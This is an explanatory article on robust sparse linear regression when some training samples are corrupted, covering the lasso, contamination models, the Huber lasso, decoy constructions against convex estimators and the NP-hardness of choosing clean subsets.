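# Robust sparse regression with contaminated training data: finding clean samples and what it costs

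## What is sparse regression with contaminated training data?

Sparse linear regression predicts a numerical response from a few features chosen from a long list of candidates. For example, a geneticist might look for the few markers, among thousands measured, that govern a disease. Robust sparse regression studies the same task when some of the training samples are false, because an experiment failed, a survey respondent lied or an attacker planted records. Statisticians have worked on outliers since the 1960s, but fast methods that tolerate a fixed share of bad samples in data with many features came much later. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) still described them as new.

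### The linear model and the lasso

Each sample pairs a list of p feature values, x_i, with a response y_i. In the linear model

y_i = ⟨x_i, β*⟩ + e_i,  i = 1, …, n,

the response is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise e_i of standard deviation σ. The angle brackets stand for the weighted sum, and the unknown weights β* are the true coefficients. The model is sparse when only k of the p coefficients differ from zero, with k much smaller than p. The features with nonzero coefficients form the support.

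Sparsity matters most when p exceeds n. Ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors, then typically has infinitely many perfect fits, all of which reproduce the noise along with the signal. One could search instead for the best fit that uses only k features, but that problem is NP-hard: nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The usual substitute is the lasso. In the form that Wainwright (2006) analysed in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, it chooses β to minimise

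(1/2n) Σ (y_i − ⟨x_i, β⟩)² + λ‖β‖₁,

where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and λ is a number that the analyst sets. The first term measures misfit. The second charges a price of λ for every unit of coefficient, and the price per unit stays the same however close to zero the coefficient already is. A feature therefore keeps a nonzero coefficient only if it reduces the misfit fast enough to cover the charge. Other coefficients land at exactly zero, and the survivors shrink somewhat. The method has lasted: Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, name it among the prominent tools of their field, with applications in genomics, neuroscience, medical imaging and finance.

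On clean data the lasso needs surprisingly few samples, a number of the order of k log p. For independent standard Gaussian features Wainwright found the exact threshold,

n > 2k log(p − k) + k + 1.

As the problem grows, the probability that the lasso finds the support tends to one above this sample size and to zero below it. If 10 features matter, the formula gives about 177 samples for 4,000 features in total and about 287 for a million. In Wainwright's simulations, with 128 to 512 features, the success rate rose steeply around the predicted sample size, and more steeply in the larger problems.

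The guarantee depends on assumptions about the features and the true coefficients. No irrelevant feature may be too easy to reconstruct from the relevant ones, which means that when it is regressed on them, the absolute coefficients must sum to less than one. The relevant features must not nearly duplicate one another. Each true coefficient must be large enough to detect despite the noise and the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Some such assumptions are unavoidable, since sparse recovery is NP-hard in the worst case even when every sample is clean, as Liu, Shen and colleagues (2018) note in *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression*.

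### One bad sample in ten

Contamination can undo all of this very cheaply. Take a single feature, a true slope of 1 and no noise. Nine clean samples have x = 1 or x = −1, with y = x. The tenth is corrupted and sits at (10, −10). The least-squares slope for a line through the origin is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

(9 − 100) / (9 + 100) = −91/109 ≈ −0.83.

Nine of the ten samples lie exactly on the true line, but the fitted line slopes the wrong way. The least-squares slope is an average of the individual samples' slopes y/x, weighted by x². The nine clean samples have a slope of 1 and a total weight of 9, while the corrupted sample has a slope of −1 and a weight of 100, so the fitted slope is −0.83. The lasso penalty does not help, because it can only pull this slope towards zero. Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013) state more generally, in *Robust High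 Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, that one corrupted entry in the features or responses is enough to make the standard lasso fail.

Fitting the line first and then discarding the sample that fits worst would remove a clean sample and keep the corrupted one. At the fitted slope, the corrupted sample misses the line by about 1.65, while every clean sample misses it by about 1.83.

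The false feature value causes this. If the adversary had to leave the tenth feature value at 1 and could alter only the response, it would need a response of about −17.3 to drag the slope to −0.83. That sample would then miss the fitted line by about 16.5, nine times as much as any other. In this example, corrupting the feature hides the large error that would otherwise reveal the corrupted sample.

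### Models of contamination

A theorem about robustness must specify what the adversary may do. The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of training samples that are corrupted. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines seven contamination models for regression without sparsity and ranks them by strength. One model is weaker than another if the second allows every data distribution that the first allows. A guarantee under one model therefore also holds under any weaker model, and a proof of impossibility also holds under any stronger one.

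Oblivious contamination is the mildest kind. With probability ε, a response receives an arbitrary error or an arbitrary value, chosen without regard to the features. An example is a sensor that returns garbage at random moments. Response-only corruption also leaves the features intact, but the false response may depend on them. For example, a clerk might falsify sale prices only for houses with a garden.

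Huber's model, which dates from 1964, extends the corruption to whole samples. Each sample comes from the true linear model with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε:

(x_i, y_i) ~ (1 − ε)P + εQ.

Q can be any joint distribution over the features and the response, so the adversary can now produce the point (10, −10). But the false samples are still chosen at random, and the adversary cannot react to the clean samples or remove any of them.

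The strongest of the standard models lifts those limits. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) defines it as follows. The algorithm specifies a sample size n, and n clean samples are drawn. An adversary with unlimited computing power inspects them all, replaces any εn of them with arbitrary samples, and returns the full set without marking which ones it changed. Unlike in Huber's mixture, the adversary can delete clean samples. If only a few patients in a study carry a certain gene variant, the adversary can remove those patients, leaving no data on the variant's effect. Liu and colleagues use this model for sparse regression, and *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) likewise lets an adversary arbitrarily corrupt up to εn whole samples.

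Whether more data can bring the error to zero depends on the contamination model. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that under replacement, with ε fixed, no method's error tends to zero as n grows, and the same holds under Huber's model. Under oblivious contamination and response-only corruption, the error can tend to zero if ε is small and the chance of corruption is at most ε at every feature value. But an adversary might be allowed to falsify most responses where some feature is large and few elsewhere, so that only the average rate equals ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the error then cannot tend to zero, even though every feature value is genuine. They rank this uneven version as stronger than response-only corruption at an even rate. It is neither weaker nor stronger than Huber's model, because the features stay clean but the share of false responses at particular feature values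 can exceed ε.

Chen and colleagues also study a harsher variant, in which the adversary may alter a limited number of entries in each column of the data table, and the altered entries can fall in different rows from one column to the next. In a table of 1,600 samples and 4,000 features, one bad entry per feature is enough to put an error into every sample. There is then no clean subset (a set of samples that all come from the true model) for a learner to find.

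### Coefficients, support and predictions

Robustness results also differ in what they guarantee. Many bound the coefficient error ‖β̂ − β*‖₂, the straight-line distance between the estimated coefficients β̂ and the true ones β*. Others guarantee support recovery, which means identifying exactly the features in the support. A third possible goal is a small prediction error, the average squared gap between ⟨x, β̂⟩ and ⟨x, β*⟩ on fresh clean samples. Errors on corrupted samples do not count, since the aim is to fit only the clean data.

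When the features are independent with mean zero and variance one, prediction error is the square of coefficient error. When features are correlated, an estimate can have a small prediction error and a large coefficient error. For example, suppose two features with mean zero and variance one have a correlation of 0.99, and only the first one matters, with a coefficient of 1. An estimate that puts the coefficient of 1 on the second feature instead has a coefficient error of √2 and the wrong support, but its prediction error is only 0.02. This estimate would be good enough for forecasting, but a biologist who used it to decide which gene to study would choose the wrong one.

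Small coefficient error does not guarantee the right support either. If the true coefficients are 1 and 0.01, an estimate of 1 and 0 is off by only 0.01 and has lost half of the support. The ten-sample example shows the reverse. Its fitted slope is not zero, so the support is formally correct, while the coefficient is off by 1.83 and every prediction has the wrong sign. (Wainwright's criterion for success also requires correct signs, and would count this as a failure.)

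Chen and colleagues call support recovery more stringent than bounding the coefficient error or the loss. It is more stringent because it depends on b, the absolute value of the smallest nonzero coefficient. If the coefficient error is below b/2, the learner can recover the support exactly by deleting every estimated coefficient smaller than b/2. If the error is larger, no such cutoff is guaranteed to work. In Huber's model, the worst-case coefficient error has a floor proportional to σε, so features whose coefficients lie below that floor may be impossible to identify with any number of samples. The results of Wainwright and of Chen and colleagues mainly concern the support, while those of Liu and colleagues and of Diakonikolas and colleagues concern the coefficients. Applying either kind of result to the other question requires checking b and the correlations between features.

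### Why screening the samples beforehand fails

The false record in the ten-sample example was easy to spot because its feature value was 10. This advantage disappears when there are many features. With 4,000 independent standard Gaussian features, the length of a clean feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is close to √4000, or about 63, and rarely differs from that by more than 2. About eleven of its entries exceed 3 in absolute value by chance alone, so an occasional large entry is not proof that a sample is false.

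An adversary can submit a sample whose 4,000 entries are all +1 or −1. Its length is exactly √4000 and none of its entries is extreme, so it passes a check on either. If 5% of the samples share one such pattern of signs, they shift the average feature vector by 0.05 × √4000, or about 3.2. A search for duplicates would catch these samples, but the adversary could evade it by adding a little noise to each copy. Diakonikolas and Kane identify the central difficulty of the field as the inability to pick out individual outliers in high dimensions, even when together they move the mean a long way. Pruning removes the extreme outliers but usually leaves enough of the others to spoil the estimate. Regression has the same problem because least squares and the lasso both use averages over the samples, chiefly the average product of each feature with the response.

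The problem is also circular. Chen and colleagues argue that a false sample looks odd only in relation to the few features that matter, known as the support, so the learner would need to know the support at least roughly before it could recognise the outliers. But it would have to remove the outliers before it could find the support.

The researchers tested this in a simulation with 1,600 clean samples and 4,000 features, of which ten were relevant. The corrupted samples followed the true coefficients with their signs reversed. Their entries on the ten relevant features were three standard deviations from zero, which is unremarkable among 4,000 features. The adversary then scaled the entries on the irrelevant features so that a decoy set of coefficients, which used none of the relevant features, fitted the false responses perfectly. The researchers tried two ways of screening the data before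 running a lasso with a robust loss (a measure of fit that grows more slowly than the squared error for large errors). One shrank the largest entries to a standard size, and the other discarded the samples with the most large entries. Neither improved the results significantly, and once outliers passed about 4%, these methods returned coefficients close to zero. This was one attack on synthetic data, run by researchers who were proposing a rival method, so the 4% figure does not establish a general threshold.

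## Is it enough to use a loss that large errors affect less?

Squared error gives an error of 10 a hundred times the weight of an error of 1, so one false sample can outweigh many clean ones. One remedy is to keep the lasso but replace the squared error with a robust loss. Whether this works depends mostly on what the adversary can falsify. A lasso with a robust loss comes close to the best accuracy any method can guarantee if the adversary can change only responses, but it can pick entirely the wrong features if the adversary can also change the feature values of a single sample.

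### The Huber loss as one correction per sample

Write t = y_i − ⟨x_i, β⟩ for the error of a sample. The Huber loss, which dates from 1964, equals the squared error up to a threshold τ and grows in a straight line beyond it:

H_τ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ τ,
H_τ(t) = τ|t| − τ²/2 if |t| > τ.

Its slope never exceeds τ. A sample that misses by a million therefore pulls on the coefficients no harder than a sample with the same features that misses by τ. With this loss in place of the squared error, the lasso becomes the Huber lasso, which minimises

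(1/n) Σ H_τ(y_i − ⟨x_i, β⟩) + λ‖β‖₁.

The same estimate comes out of a procedure that looks quite different. Keep the squared error, but give every sample its own free correction z_i, and charge τ for each unit of correction:

(1/2n) Σ (y_i − ⟨x_i, β⟩ − z_i)² + (τ/n) Σ |z_i| + λ‖β‖₁.

The two agree because minimizing over the corrections with β fixed gives the Huber loss for each sample. Up to the common factor 1/n, a sample with error t and correction z contributes (t − z)²/2 + τ|z|. If |t| ≤ τ, moving z away from zero reduces the squared term by at most |t| per unit and increases the penalty by τ per unit, so the best correction is zero and the contribution is t²/2. If |t| > τ, the best correction leaves a remaining error of size τ. The correction then has size |t| − τ, and the contribution is τ²/2 + τ(|t| − τ) = τ|t| − τ²/2.

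Dalalyan and Thompson (2019), in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ₁-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, point out that any lasso program can solve the second form. The analyst adds n artificial features to the data, each nonzero in only one sample, and their coefficients are the corrections. The problem is convex, so any local minimum an algorithm finds is also a global minimum. *Out-of-sample error estimate for robust M-estimators with convex penalty* (2020) notes that the samples with nonzero corrections are exactly the ones that the fit treats as outliers, so the method also produces a list of suspect samples without searching over subsets.

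In the earlier ten-sample example, nine clean samples lie on the line y = x and a tenth, at x = 1, has a false response of −17.3. Least squares gave a slope of −0.83. The Huber loss with τ = 1 and no penalty gives a slope of 8/9, or about 0.89. The tenth sample receives a correction of about −17.2, and the clean samples receive none. A false response of −17 million would produce the same slope.

### False responses with genuine features

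Dalalyan and Thompson prove that the Huber lasso is nearly optimal when the adversary can replace any εn responses but no features. They assume Gaussian features, possibly correlated, and Gaussian noise. If k log p + εn log n is at most a small constant times n, then with high probability the square root of the prediction error is at most a constant times

σ ( √(k log p / n) + ε log n ).

The first term is the error the lasso would have on clean data, and the second is the effect of the corruption. The minimax error, the smallest worst-case error any method can guarantee, has the same form but with log(p/k) in place of log p and without the factor log n. The Huber lasso's error is therefore within logarithmic factors of the minimax error.

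Earlier analyses of the same estimator gave √ε where this bound has ε. At 1% contamination, this lowers the bound from 0.1σ to 0.01σ, ignoring constants and logarithms. The improvement came entirely from the proof. The earlier proofs bounded the errors in the coefficients and in the corrections together, and Dalalyan and Thompson think that this joint bound probably cannot be improved. But the coefficients can be estimated more accurately than the corrections, because Gaussian features are almost uncorrelated with any pattern of a few corrections, and errors in the corrections therefore barely affect the coefficients.

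This separation, which statisticians call incoherence, can fail. If each feature were nonzero in only one sample, its coefficient and that sample's correction would have the same effect, and the data would determine only their sum.

The theorem permits a share of contamination that shrinks like 1/log n, so it does not cover a fixed share of 10% once n is large enough. Dalalyan and Thompson also concede that their constants are too large to be of practical use. But in their simulation with 1,000 samples, 100 features and up to 25% false responses, the root-mean-square error grew only in proportion to ε. That simulation did not test the harder case that motivates the lasso, in which there are more features than samples.

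*Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression* (Karmalkar and Price, 2019) analyses a different convex method, which minimises the sum of the absolute errors subject to a limit on ‖β‖₁. With independent standard Gaussian features, this method succeeds when the fraction of false responses is below about 0.239. It needs on the order of k log(p/k) samples, which is within a constant factor of what clean data would require.

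The number 0.239 comes from a short argument. Suppose that the clean responses contain no noise, and let h = β̂ − β* be the error of the estimate. The true coefficients fit every clean sample exactly, so moving from β* to β̂ adds |⟨x_i, h⟩| to the error of each clean sample. On a corrupted sample, the move can save at most |⟨x_i, h⟩|. The total error of β̂ can therefore be as low as that of β* only if

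Σ_corrupted |⟨x_i, h⟩| ≥ Σ_clean |⟨x_i, h⟩|.

The values ⟨x_i, h⟩ follow a Gaussian distribution, and the adversary's best strategy is to corrupt the samples with the largest |⟨x_i, h⟩|. Values more than t standard deviations from zero make up a fraction e^(−t²/2) of the total absolute value. This fraction is one half at t = √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, and 23.9% of the samples lie farther from zero than that. An adversary who controls a smaller share of the samples cannot satisfy the inequality unless h = 0, in which case the estimate is exact.

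The threshold is a limit of absolute-error regression, not of the problem itself. Karmalkar and Price give an attack that succeeds above the threshold by setting the response to zero in the samples where |⟨x_i, β*⟩| is largest. Setting all coefficients to zero then gives a smaller total absolute error than the true coefficients do. Raising each absolute error to a power below one before summing increases the threshold, which approaches one half as the power approaches zero. But this loss is not convex, and minimising it appears to be NP-hard in general. Karmalkar and Price left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can tolerate every contamination fraction below one half.

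Tolerating contamination of 0.239 also does not guarantee an accurate estimate. When the clean responses are noisy, the error bound is proportional to the average absolute noise, and more samples do not reduce it, because Karmalkar and Price let an adversary choose this noise too. Dalalyan and Thompson's bound does fall with more samples, towards a multiple of σε log n, but only for a much smaller ε.

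### Setting the threshold without knowing the noise

The threshold τ and the penalty λ in Dalalyan and Thompson's theorem are both proportional to the noise level σ. An analyst rarely knows σ, and outliers inflate the usual estimates of it. Assuming too small a value can make the fit fail, while too large a value loosens the error guarantee.

Sasai and Fujisawa (2025), in *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, alternate between estimating the coefficients and estimating the noise level. They start with a deliberately high guess for the average absolute noise. Each round fits a penalised Huber regression with a threshold proportional to the current guess, then divides the absolute errors of the fit into blocks and takes the median of the block averages. A few corrupted samples can spoil only a few blocks, so they have little effect on this median.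 The method multiplies the median by 8 to keep the next guess above the true noise level. A guess that is far too high shrinks by a constant factor each round until it is within a constant multiple of the true level.

The penalty charges more per unit for larger coefficients than for smaller ones, which removes the need to know k. The analyst does not need to know the number of outliers either. For standard Gaussian features, the coefficient error is at most a constant times the average absolute noise multiplied by

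√(k log(p/k)/n) + ε√(log(1/ε)),

plus a term that depends on the desired probability of success. This matches the version that knows the noise level, up to constants. The noise needs only a finite variance, so it can produce occasional very large errors of its own.

The method still needs some tuning because it has constants that depend on the distribution of the features, and Sasai and Fujisawa admit that one of these is difficult to estimate. Taken literally, the explicit constants in their proof require more than 2,300 blocks of at least 16 million samples each. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how the error scales than for how the method would perform on a dataset of ordinary size.

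### When most responses are false

Under oblivious contamination, a robust loss can succeed even if nearly all the responses are false. *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer, 2020) explains this with the median.

Take one feature that is +1 or −1 at random, and divide each response by its feature. The ratio is

y_i/x_i = β* + e_i/x_i,

where e_i now includes any corruption. The adversary fixed e_i without knowing the sign of x_i, so a false ratio is as likely to fall above β* as below it. The false ratios split almost evenly, while the clean ones crowd around β*. Suppose that 10,000 samples out of a million are clean. The number of false ratios above β* and the number below it will typically differ by about 1,000. The 10,000 clean ratios easily outnumber that difference, so the median lands among them.

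An adversary who sees the features can put every false ratio on the same side. If they control 10% of the samples and the noise is Gaussian, they can move the median by about 0.14σ, and collecting more data does not reduce this shift.

With many features, the Huber loss does the work of the median. The cap on its slope limits the pull of each false sample, and these pulls point in unrelated directions, so their average shrinks as n grows. The clean samples give the loss its curvature near β*, which keeps the minimum from drifting. d'Orsi and colleagues bound the coefficient error by the average pull divided by the curvature. They count a sample as clean if its noise is at most 1 in absolute value. With r clean samples and independent standard Gaussian features, the squared coefficient error is then of the order of

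(p/r) × (n/r),

once n is at least a constant times p(n/r)². They also show that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The first factor is roughly the squared error a learner could achieve if it knew which samples were clean and used only those. The second factor, n/r, is how much that error grows when the learner doesn't know. If 1% of the responses are clean, the squared error is about 100 times as large. The learner doesn't have to identify the clean samples to achieve this.

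For sparse regression, d'Orsi and colleagues use medians directly. In its basic form, their algorithm computes the median of y_i/x_ij for every feature j, subtracts the resulting fit from the responses, and repeats this on fresh samples. A sparse version has squared error of order (k log p / r) × (n/r) and runs in time proportional to the size of the data table. It requires independent standard Gaussian features, the value of k and an upper bound on the size of β*. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) returns to the Huber loss and adds a penalty suited to sparse coefficients, again with optimal error rates.

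Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, reach a similar result by repeatedly discarding samples with large errors. Their method uses about k log² p samples in the sparse case. They describe the tolerated share of corruption as 1 − o(1), meaning that it tends to one as n grows, but it does so very slowly. Their theorem for regression without sparsity requires the clean share to be at least a constant divided by log log n. If that constant were 1, a million samples would allow about 62% corruption. The analysis by d'Orsi and colleagues allows the clean share to fall much faster, to the order of √(p/n).

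### One false row is enough

All of these guarantees assume that the features are uncorrupted. In the original ten-sample example, where the corrupted sample was at (10, −10), the Huber loss does worse than least squares. With τ = 1, it gives a slope of −0.91, compared with −0.83 for least squares. The corrupted sample misses the Huber line by 0.9, which is below the threshold, so it receives no correction. Each of the nine clean samples misses by 1.91 and receives a correction of size 0.91, so the list of suspects consists of the nine clean samples.

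Chen and colleagues proved in 2013 that this kind of failure affects a broad class of methods. Their theorem covers any estimator that minimises f(y − Xβ) subject to h(β) ≤ R, where y − Xβ is the list of all n errors, f is a convex loss and h is a convex penalty. The lasso and the Huber lasso both fit this form, because limiting the penalty to R is equivalent to adding it to the loss with a suitable weight λ.

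The theorem makes mild assumptions about the method. The loss f must grow without bound as any nonzero list of errors is scaled up, and replacing some of the errors with zeros must never increase it. The penalty h must not depend on the order of the coefficients, and R must be large enough to allow β*. The assumptions about the adversary are more demanding. The adversary must control at least one whole sample, know the clean data and β*, and be able to enter arbitrarily large values for both the features and the response. There must also be at least k irrelevant features. Under these conditions, the adversary can ensure that the optimal estimate has the wrong support for any such R.

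The proof constructs a decoy:

1. Choose k irrelevant features, and let β′ be a copy of β* with its nonzero coefficients moved onto them. Since h ignores the order of the coefficients, h(β′) = h(β*) ≤ R, so the method is free to choose β′.

2. Build the corrupted sample. Set the relevant features to zero. Set each decoy feature to L or −L, matching the sign of its coefficient in β′. Set the remaining features to zero and the response to ⟨x, β′⟩, which equals L‖β*‖₁.

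3. Evaluate the loss of the decoy. It fits the corrupted sample exactly, and its errors on the clean samples do not depend on L. Its loss is therefore some finite number C, however large L becomes.

4. Evaluate any estimate that uses only the relevant features. It predicts zero for the corrupted sample, so its error there is L‖β*‖₁. Replacing its errors on the clean samples with zeros cannot increase the loss. The loss is therefore at least that of a list whose only nonzero entry is L‖β*‖₁, and this exceeds C once L is large enough.

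The decoy then has a smaller loss than every estimate that uses only the relevant features, so the optimal estimate must include at least one irrelevant feature.

The false coefficients are also substantial. To match the decoy's loss, an estimate must keep its error on the corrupted sample below some fixed number K. Its coefficients on the decoy features must then add up to at least ‖β*‖₁ − K/L in absolute value. If the method limits ‖β‖₁ to ‖β*‖₁, at most K/L remains for the coefficients on the features that matter.

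Two features are enough to show the switch. Nine clean rows have entries of +1 or −1, and the response equals feature 1. The two features agree in five of the rows and disagree in four. The corrupted row is (0, L) with response L. For coefficients a and b, the total absolute error is

5|1 − a − b| + 4|1 − a + b| + L|1 − b|.

If |a| + |b| ≤ 1, none of the expressions inside the bars is negative, and the total simplifies to

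9 + L − 9a − (L + 1)b.

Each unit of coefficient placed on feature 1 reduces the loss by 9, and each unit placed on feature 2 reduces it by L + 1. When L is below 8, the best estimate is (1, 0), which is exactly right, but when L exceeds 8 it becomes (0, 1), which puts all the weight on the wrong feature. Removing the limit on the coefficients does not change this threshold.

Under the same limit, squared error gives feature 2 a coefficient of L²/(16 + L²), which is already 0.5 at L = 4. By contrast, absolute error protects the estimate completely up to a threshold and not at all beyond it. One sample in ten is corrupted, well below the 23.9% that absolute-error regression tolerates when the features are uncorrupted.

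### Clipping large values

The construction needs an entry of more than 8 in a table where every other entry is +1 or −1. An analyst could remove or cap such values, and this works in the two-feature example. If L is at most 1, each false row adds only 1 to the saving from feature 2, so the adversary needs nine false rows to defeat nine clean ones.

Chen and colleagues accept that removing large entries would defeat their particular construction, and their theorem does not cover bounded features. They reply that a more sophisticated adversary can keep every entry moderate, and they point to the simulation with 4,000 features, in which neither form of screening helped much. In that simulation, they gave the competing methods some advantage by choosing the tuning values that produced the smallest coefficient errors, and the false responses were typically only two to three times as large as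 clean ones.

A simple calculation shows why a cap on single entries loses force as k grows. Suppose that the clean features are independent standard Gaussians, there is no noise, all k relevant coefficients equal 1, and the analyst removes every sample with an entry above 3 in absolute value. (The few clean samples that this removes are ignored here.) The adversary sets the relevant features to 0 and k decoy features to 3, with a response of 3k. Under the true coefficients, each false sample has an error of 3k. Under the decoy, each clean sample has an average absolute error of about 1.13√k. With many samples, the decoy has the smaller total once

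ε/(1 − ε) > 0.38/√k.

That is a contamination of about 11% for k = 10 and under 4% for k = 100. Each entry passes the check on its own, but their effects add up. Capping the responses as well would weaken this attack, because a response of 3k is far outside the usual range.

Clipping does restore some protection. Dalalyan and Thompson sketch a guarantee for the Huber lasso after the analyst has removed samples with very large entries. Up to logarithmic factors, the coefficient error is of the order of

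σ ( √(k/n) + (εn)^(3/2)/n ),

provided that (kεn + (εn)²) log(np) is at most a small constant times n. The number of corrupted samples can then grow only about as fast as √n. With 10,000 samples, 4,000 features and k = 10, the condition allows at most 19 corrupted samples even if the constant is as large as 1. They present this as a direction for future work and note that methods designed for corrupted features appear to do better.

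The failure occurs because a correction z_i of size L, which could repair the false row completely, adds a penalty of τL, while the decoy requires only moderate corrections on the clean rows. One could also correct the features, but those corrections would multiply the unknown coefficients and make the problem non-convex. Chen and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm with a guarantee for that problem.

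The proof does not use convexity. A loss such as log(1 + |t|), which is not convex and grows extremely slowly, still grows without limit and fails in the same way. The theorem applies unless the loss stops growing once a sample's error is large enough. A fixed penalty for each corrected sample, whatever the size of the correction, would stop the growth, but the learner would then have to choose which samples to correct.

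## Why is finding the best-fitting subset a hard search problem?

When the objective adds a fixed penalty for each corrected sample, the learner has to search over sets of samples as well as sets of features. No known algorithm does this quickly for every dataset, and several theorems suggest that none exists.

### The joint problem

Let S be the set of samples that the learner keeps. The joint problem is to choose S and β to minimise

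Σ_{i∈S} (y_i − ⟨x_i, β⟩)²  subject to |S| = m and ‖β‖₀ ≤ k,

where |S| is the number of samples in S and ‖β‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients. Thompson (2020), in *Robust subset selection*, treats it as a generalisation of two older problems. If the learner keeps every sample, it becomes best subset selection, which statisticians have studied since at least the 1960s. If there is no limit on the number of features, it becomes least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. The learner does not need to know the exact number r of clean samples, but *Outlier-robust Estimation of a Sparse Linear Model Using Invexity* (2023) requires m ≤ r, because otherwise every possible S contains a corrupted sample.

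If the learner knew the coefficients, it could find the best-fitting subset S by sorting the samples by squared error and keeping the m with the smallest errors. If it knew S and the relevant features, it could compute the coefficients by ordinary least squares. It knows neither at the start, so trimming algorithms alternate between steps like these, but they can settle on the wrong subset.

Trying every combination is out of the question even for small datasets. With 100 samples, of which 10 must go, and 1,000 features, of which 5 matter, there are

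C(100, 10) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of samples to drop,
C(1000, 5) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹² sets of features,

and about 1.4 × 10²⁶ combinations. At a billion least-squares fits per second, checking them all would take about 4.5 billion years.

Allowing the learner to keep fractions of samples does not make the search easier. Suppose each sample has a weight between 0 and 1, the weights sum to m, and the learner minimises the weighted sum of squared errors. For any fixed β, the best weights are 1 for the m samples with the smallest errors and 0 for the rest. The weighted problem therefore has the same minimum as the original and is just as hard. It is not convex either, because the weights multiply errors that depend on β.

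The search is manageable if either the number of dropped samples, q = n − m, or the number of coefficients, k, stays small. When q is fixed, there are only about n^q/q! subsets to try. When k is fixed, geometry limits the number of subsets worth trying. The m samples with the smallest errors can change only at values of β where two samples have errors of equal size. For each pair of samples, these values form two hyperplanes in the space of the k coefficients. The n(n − 1) hyperplanes from all pairs cut the space into at most on the order of n^(2k) regions, and the learner needs to check only one subset per region. For n = 100 and k = 5, however, there could be as many as 8 × 10¹⁷ regions, which is more than the number of subsets. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) combines hyperplane arrangements with the branch-and-bound search described below.

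### Dropping samples is a form of feature selection

The Huber loss came from giving each sample a correction z_i and charging for its size. Suppose that the learner instead gets q corrections of any size at no charge:

minimise Σ (y_i − ⟨x_i, β⟩ − z_i)²  subject to ‖β‖₀ ≤ k and ‖z‖₀ ≤ q.

A correction can be any size, so it can cancel a sample's error completely. The best use of the q corrections is therefore to cancel the q largest errors. This leaves the sum over the other m samples, exactly as in the joint problem. Chen and colleagues point out that the lasso with a Huber loss is the natural convex version of this search. It replaces the two limits on the number of nonzero values with penalties on their total size.

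As with the Huber lasso, the corrections are coefficients of artificial features, so finding outliers has become a problem of selecting features. If the original features number fewer than n and the learner may use all of them, it can even eliminate β. Let X be the table of features, with linearly independent columns, and let A be a matrix with n − p orthonormal rows such that AX = 0. Whatever z is, the learner can choose β so that Xβ matches the part of y − z that lies in the span of the feature columns. Only the perpendicular part is left, and its squared length is ‖A(y − z)‖². The problem is now to

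minimise ‖Ay − Az‖²  subject to ‖z‖₀ ≤ q,

which is an ordinary sparse regression. Its response is Ay, its features are the n columns of A, and q of its coefficients may be nonzero.

In the ten-sample example with the corrupted sample at (10, −10), projecting out the feature leaves a response with squared length 33.0, the total squared error of the least-squares line. Using the column for one of the clean samples reduces this by only 3.4, while using the column for the corrupted tenth sample, with a correction of −20, reduces it to zero. The sparse regression therefore finds the corrupted sample, even though that sample had the smallest error under the original fit. This example has only ten columns to try, but choosing 10 columns out of 100 again gives 1.7 × 10¹³ possibilities.

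*Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (Price, Silwal and Zhou, 2022) uses this projection to show that any algorithm for sparse regression can also solve robust regression, which the paper defines as dropping q samples with no limit on the number of features. When p ≥ n, the feature columns generally span the whole space, so projecting them out leaves nothing. The learner must then project out each candidate set of k features separately, or run one sparse regression on all p + n columns with separate limits on the number of features and corrections.

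Price and colleagues say it is unclear whether the hardness of sparse regression implies anything about robust regression. For exact fits, though, sparse regression can also be translated into robust regression. Suppose we want the solution of Bw = c with the fewest nonzero entries. Every solution has the form w₀ + Nu, where w₀ is any one solution and the columns of N span the vectors that B sends to zero. Choosing u to make the most entries zero is a robust regression with one row per entry. In *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, Jokar and Pfetsch (2007) take a related approach, looking for the sparsest solutions by searching for the largest set of constraints that can all hold at once.

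### Why a fast algorithm is unlikely

The first hardness results were for sparsity on clean data. In *Sparse Approximate Solutions to Linear-Systems*, Natarajan (1995) proved that it is NP-hard to find the vector with the fewest nonzero entries that satisfies a system of linear equations to within a given error. The literature was less clear about robust regression. According to Price and colleagues, several papers, including the one by Suggala and colleagues, cited a proof that robust regression is NP-hard, but that proof seems to be about sparse regression instead.

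Price and colleagues supply a short proof for robust regression. It starts from a puzzle called exact cover, which is known to be NP-hard: given a list of sets, pick some of them so that every element belongs to exactly one of the chosen sets. To turn the puzzle into a regression, give each set a coefficient and write three kinds of rows:

- for each set, a row that requires its coefficient to be 0;
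- for each set, another row that requires its coefficient to be 1;
- for each element, a row that requires the coefficients of the sets containing it to add up to 1.

The learner may drop as many rows as there are sets. To fit the remaining rows perfectly, it must drop at least one row from each contradictory pair, because no coefficient can be both 0 and 1. This uses every allowed drop, so all the element rows remain and every coefficient is 0 or 1. A perfect fit therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution, and the coefficients equal to 1 mark the chosen sets. A fast algorithm for robust regression would solve every such puzzle quickly.

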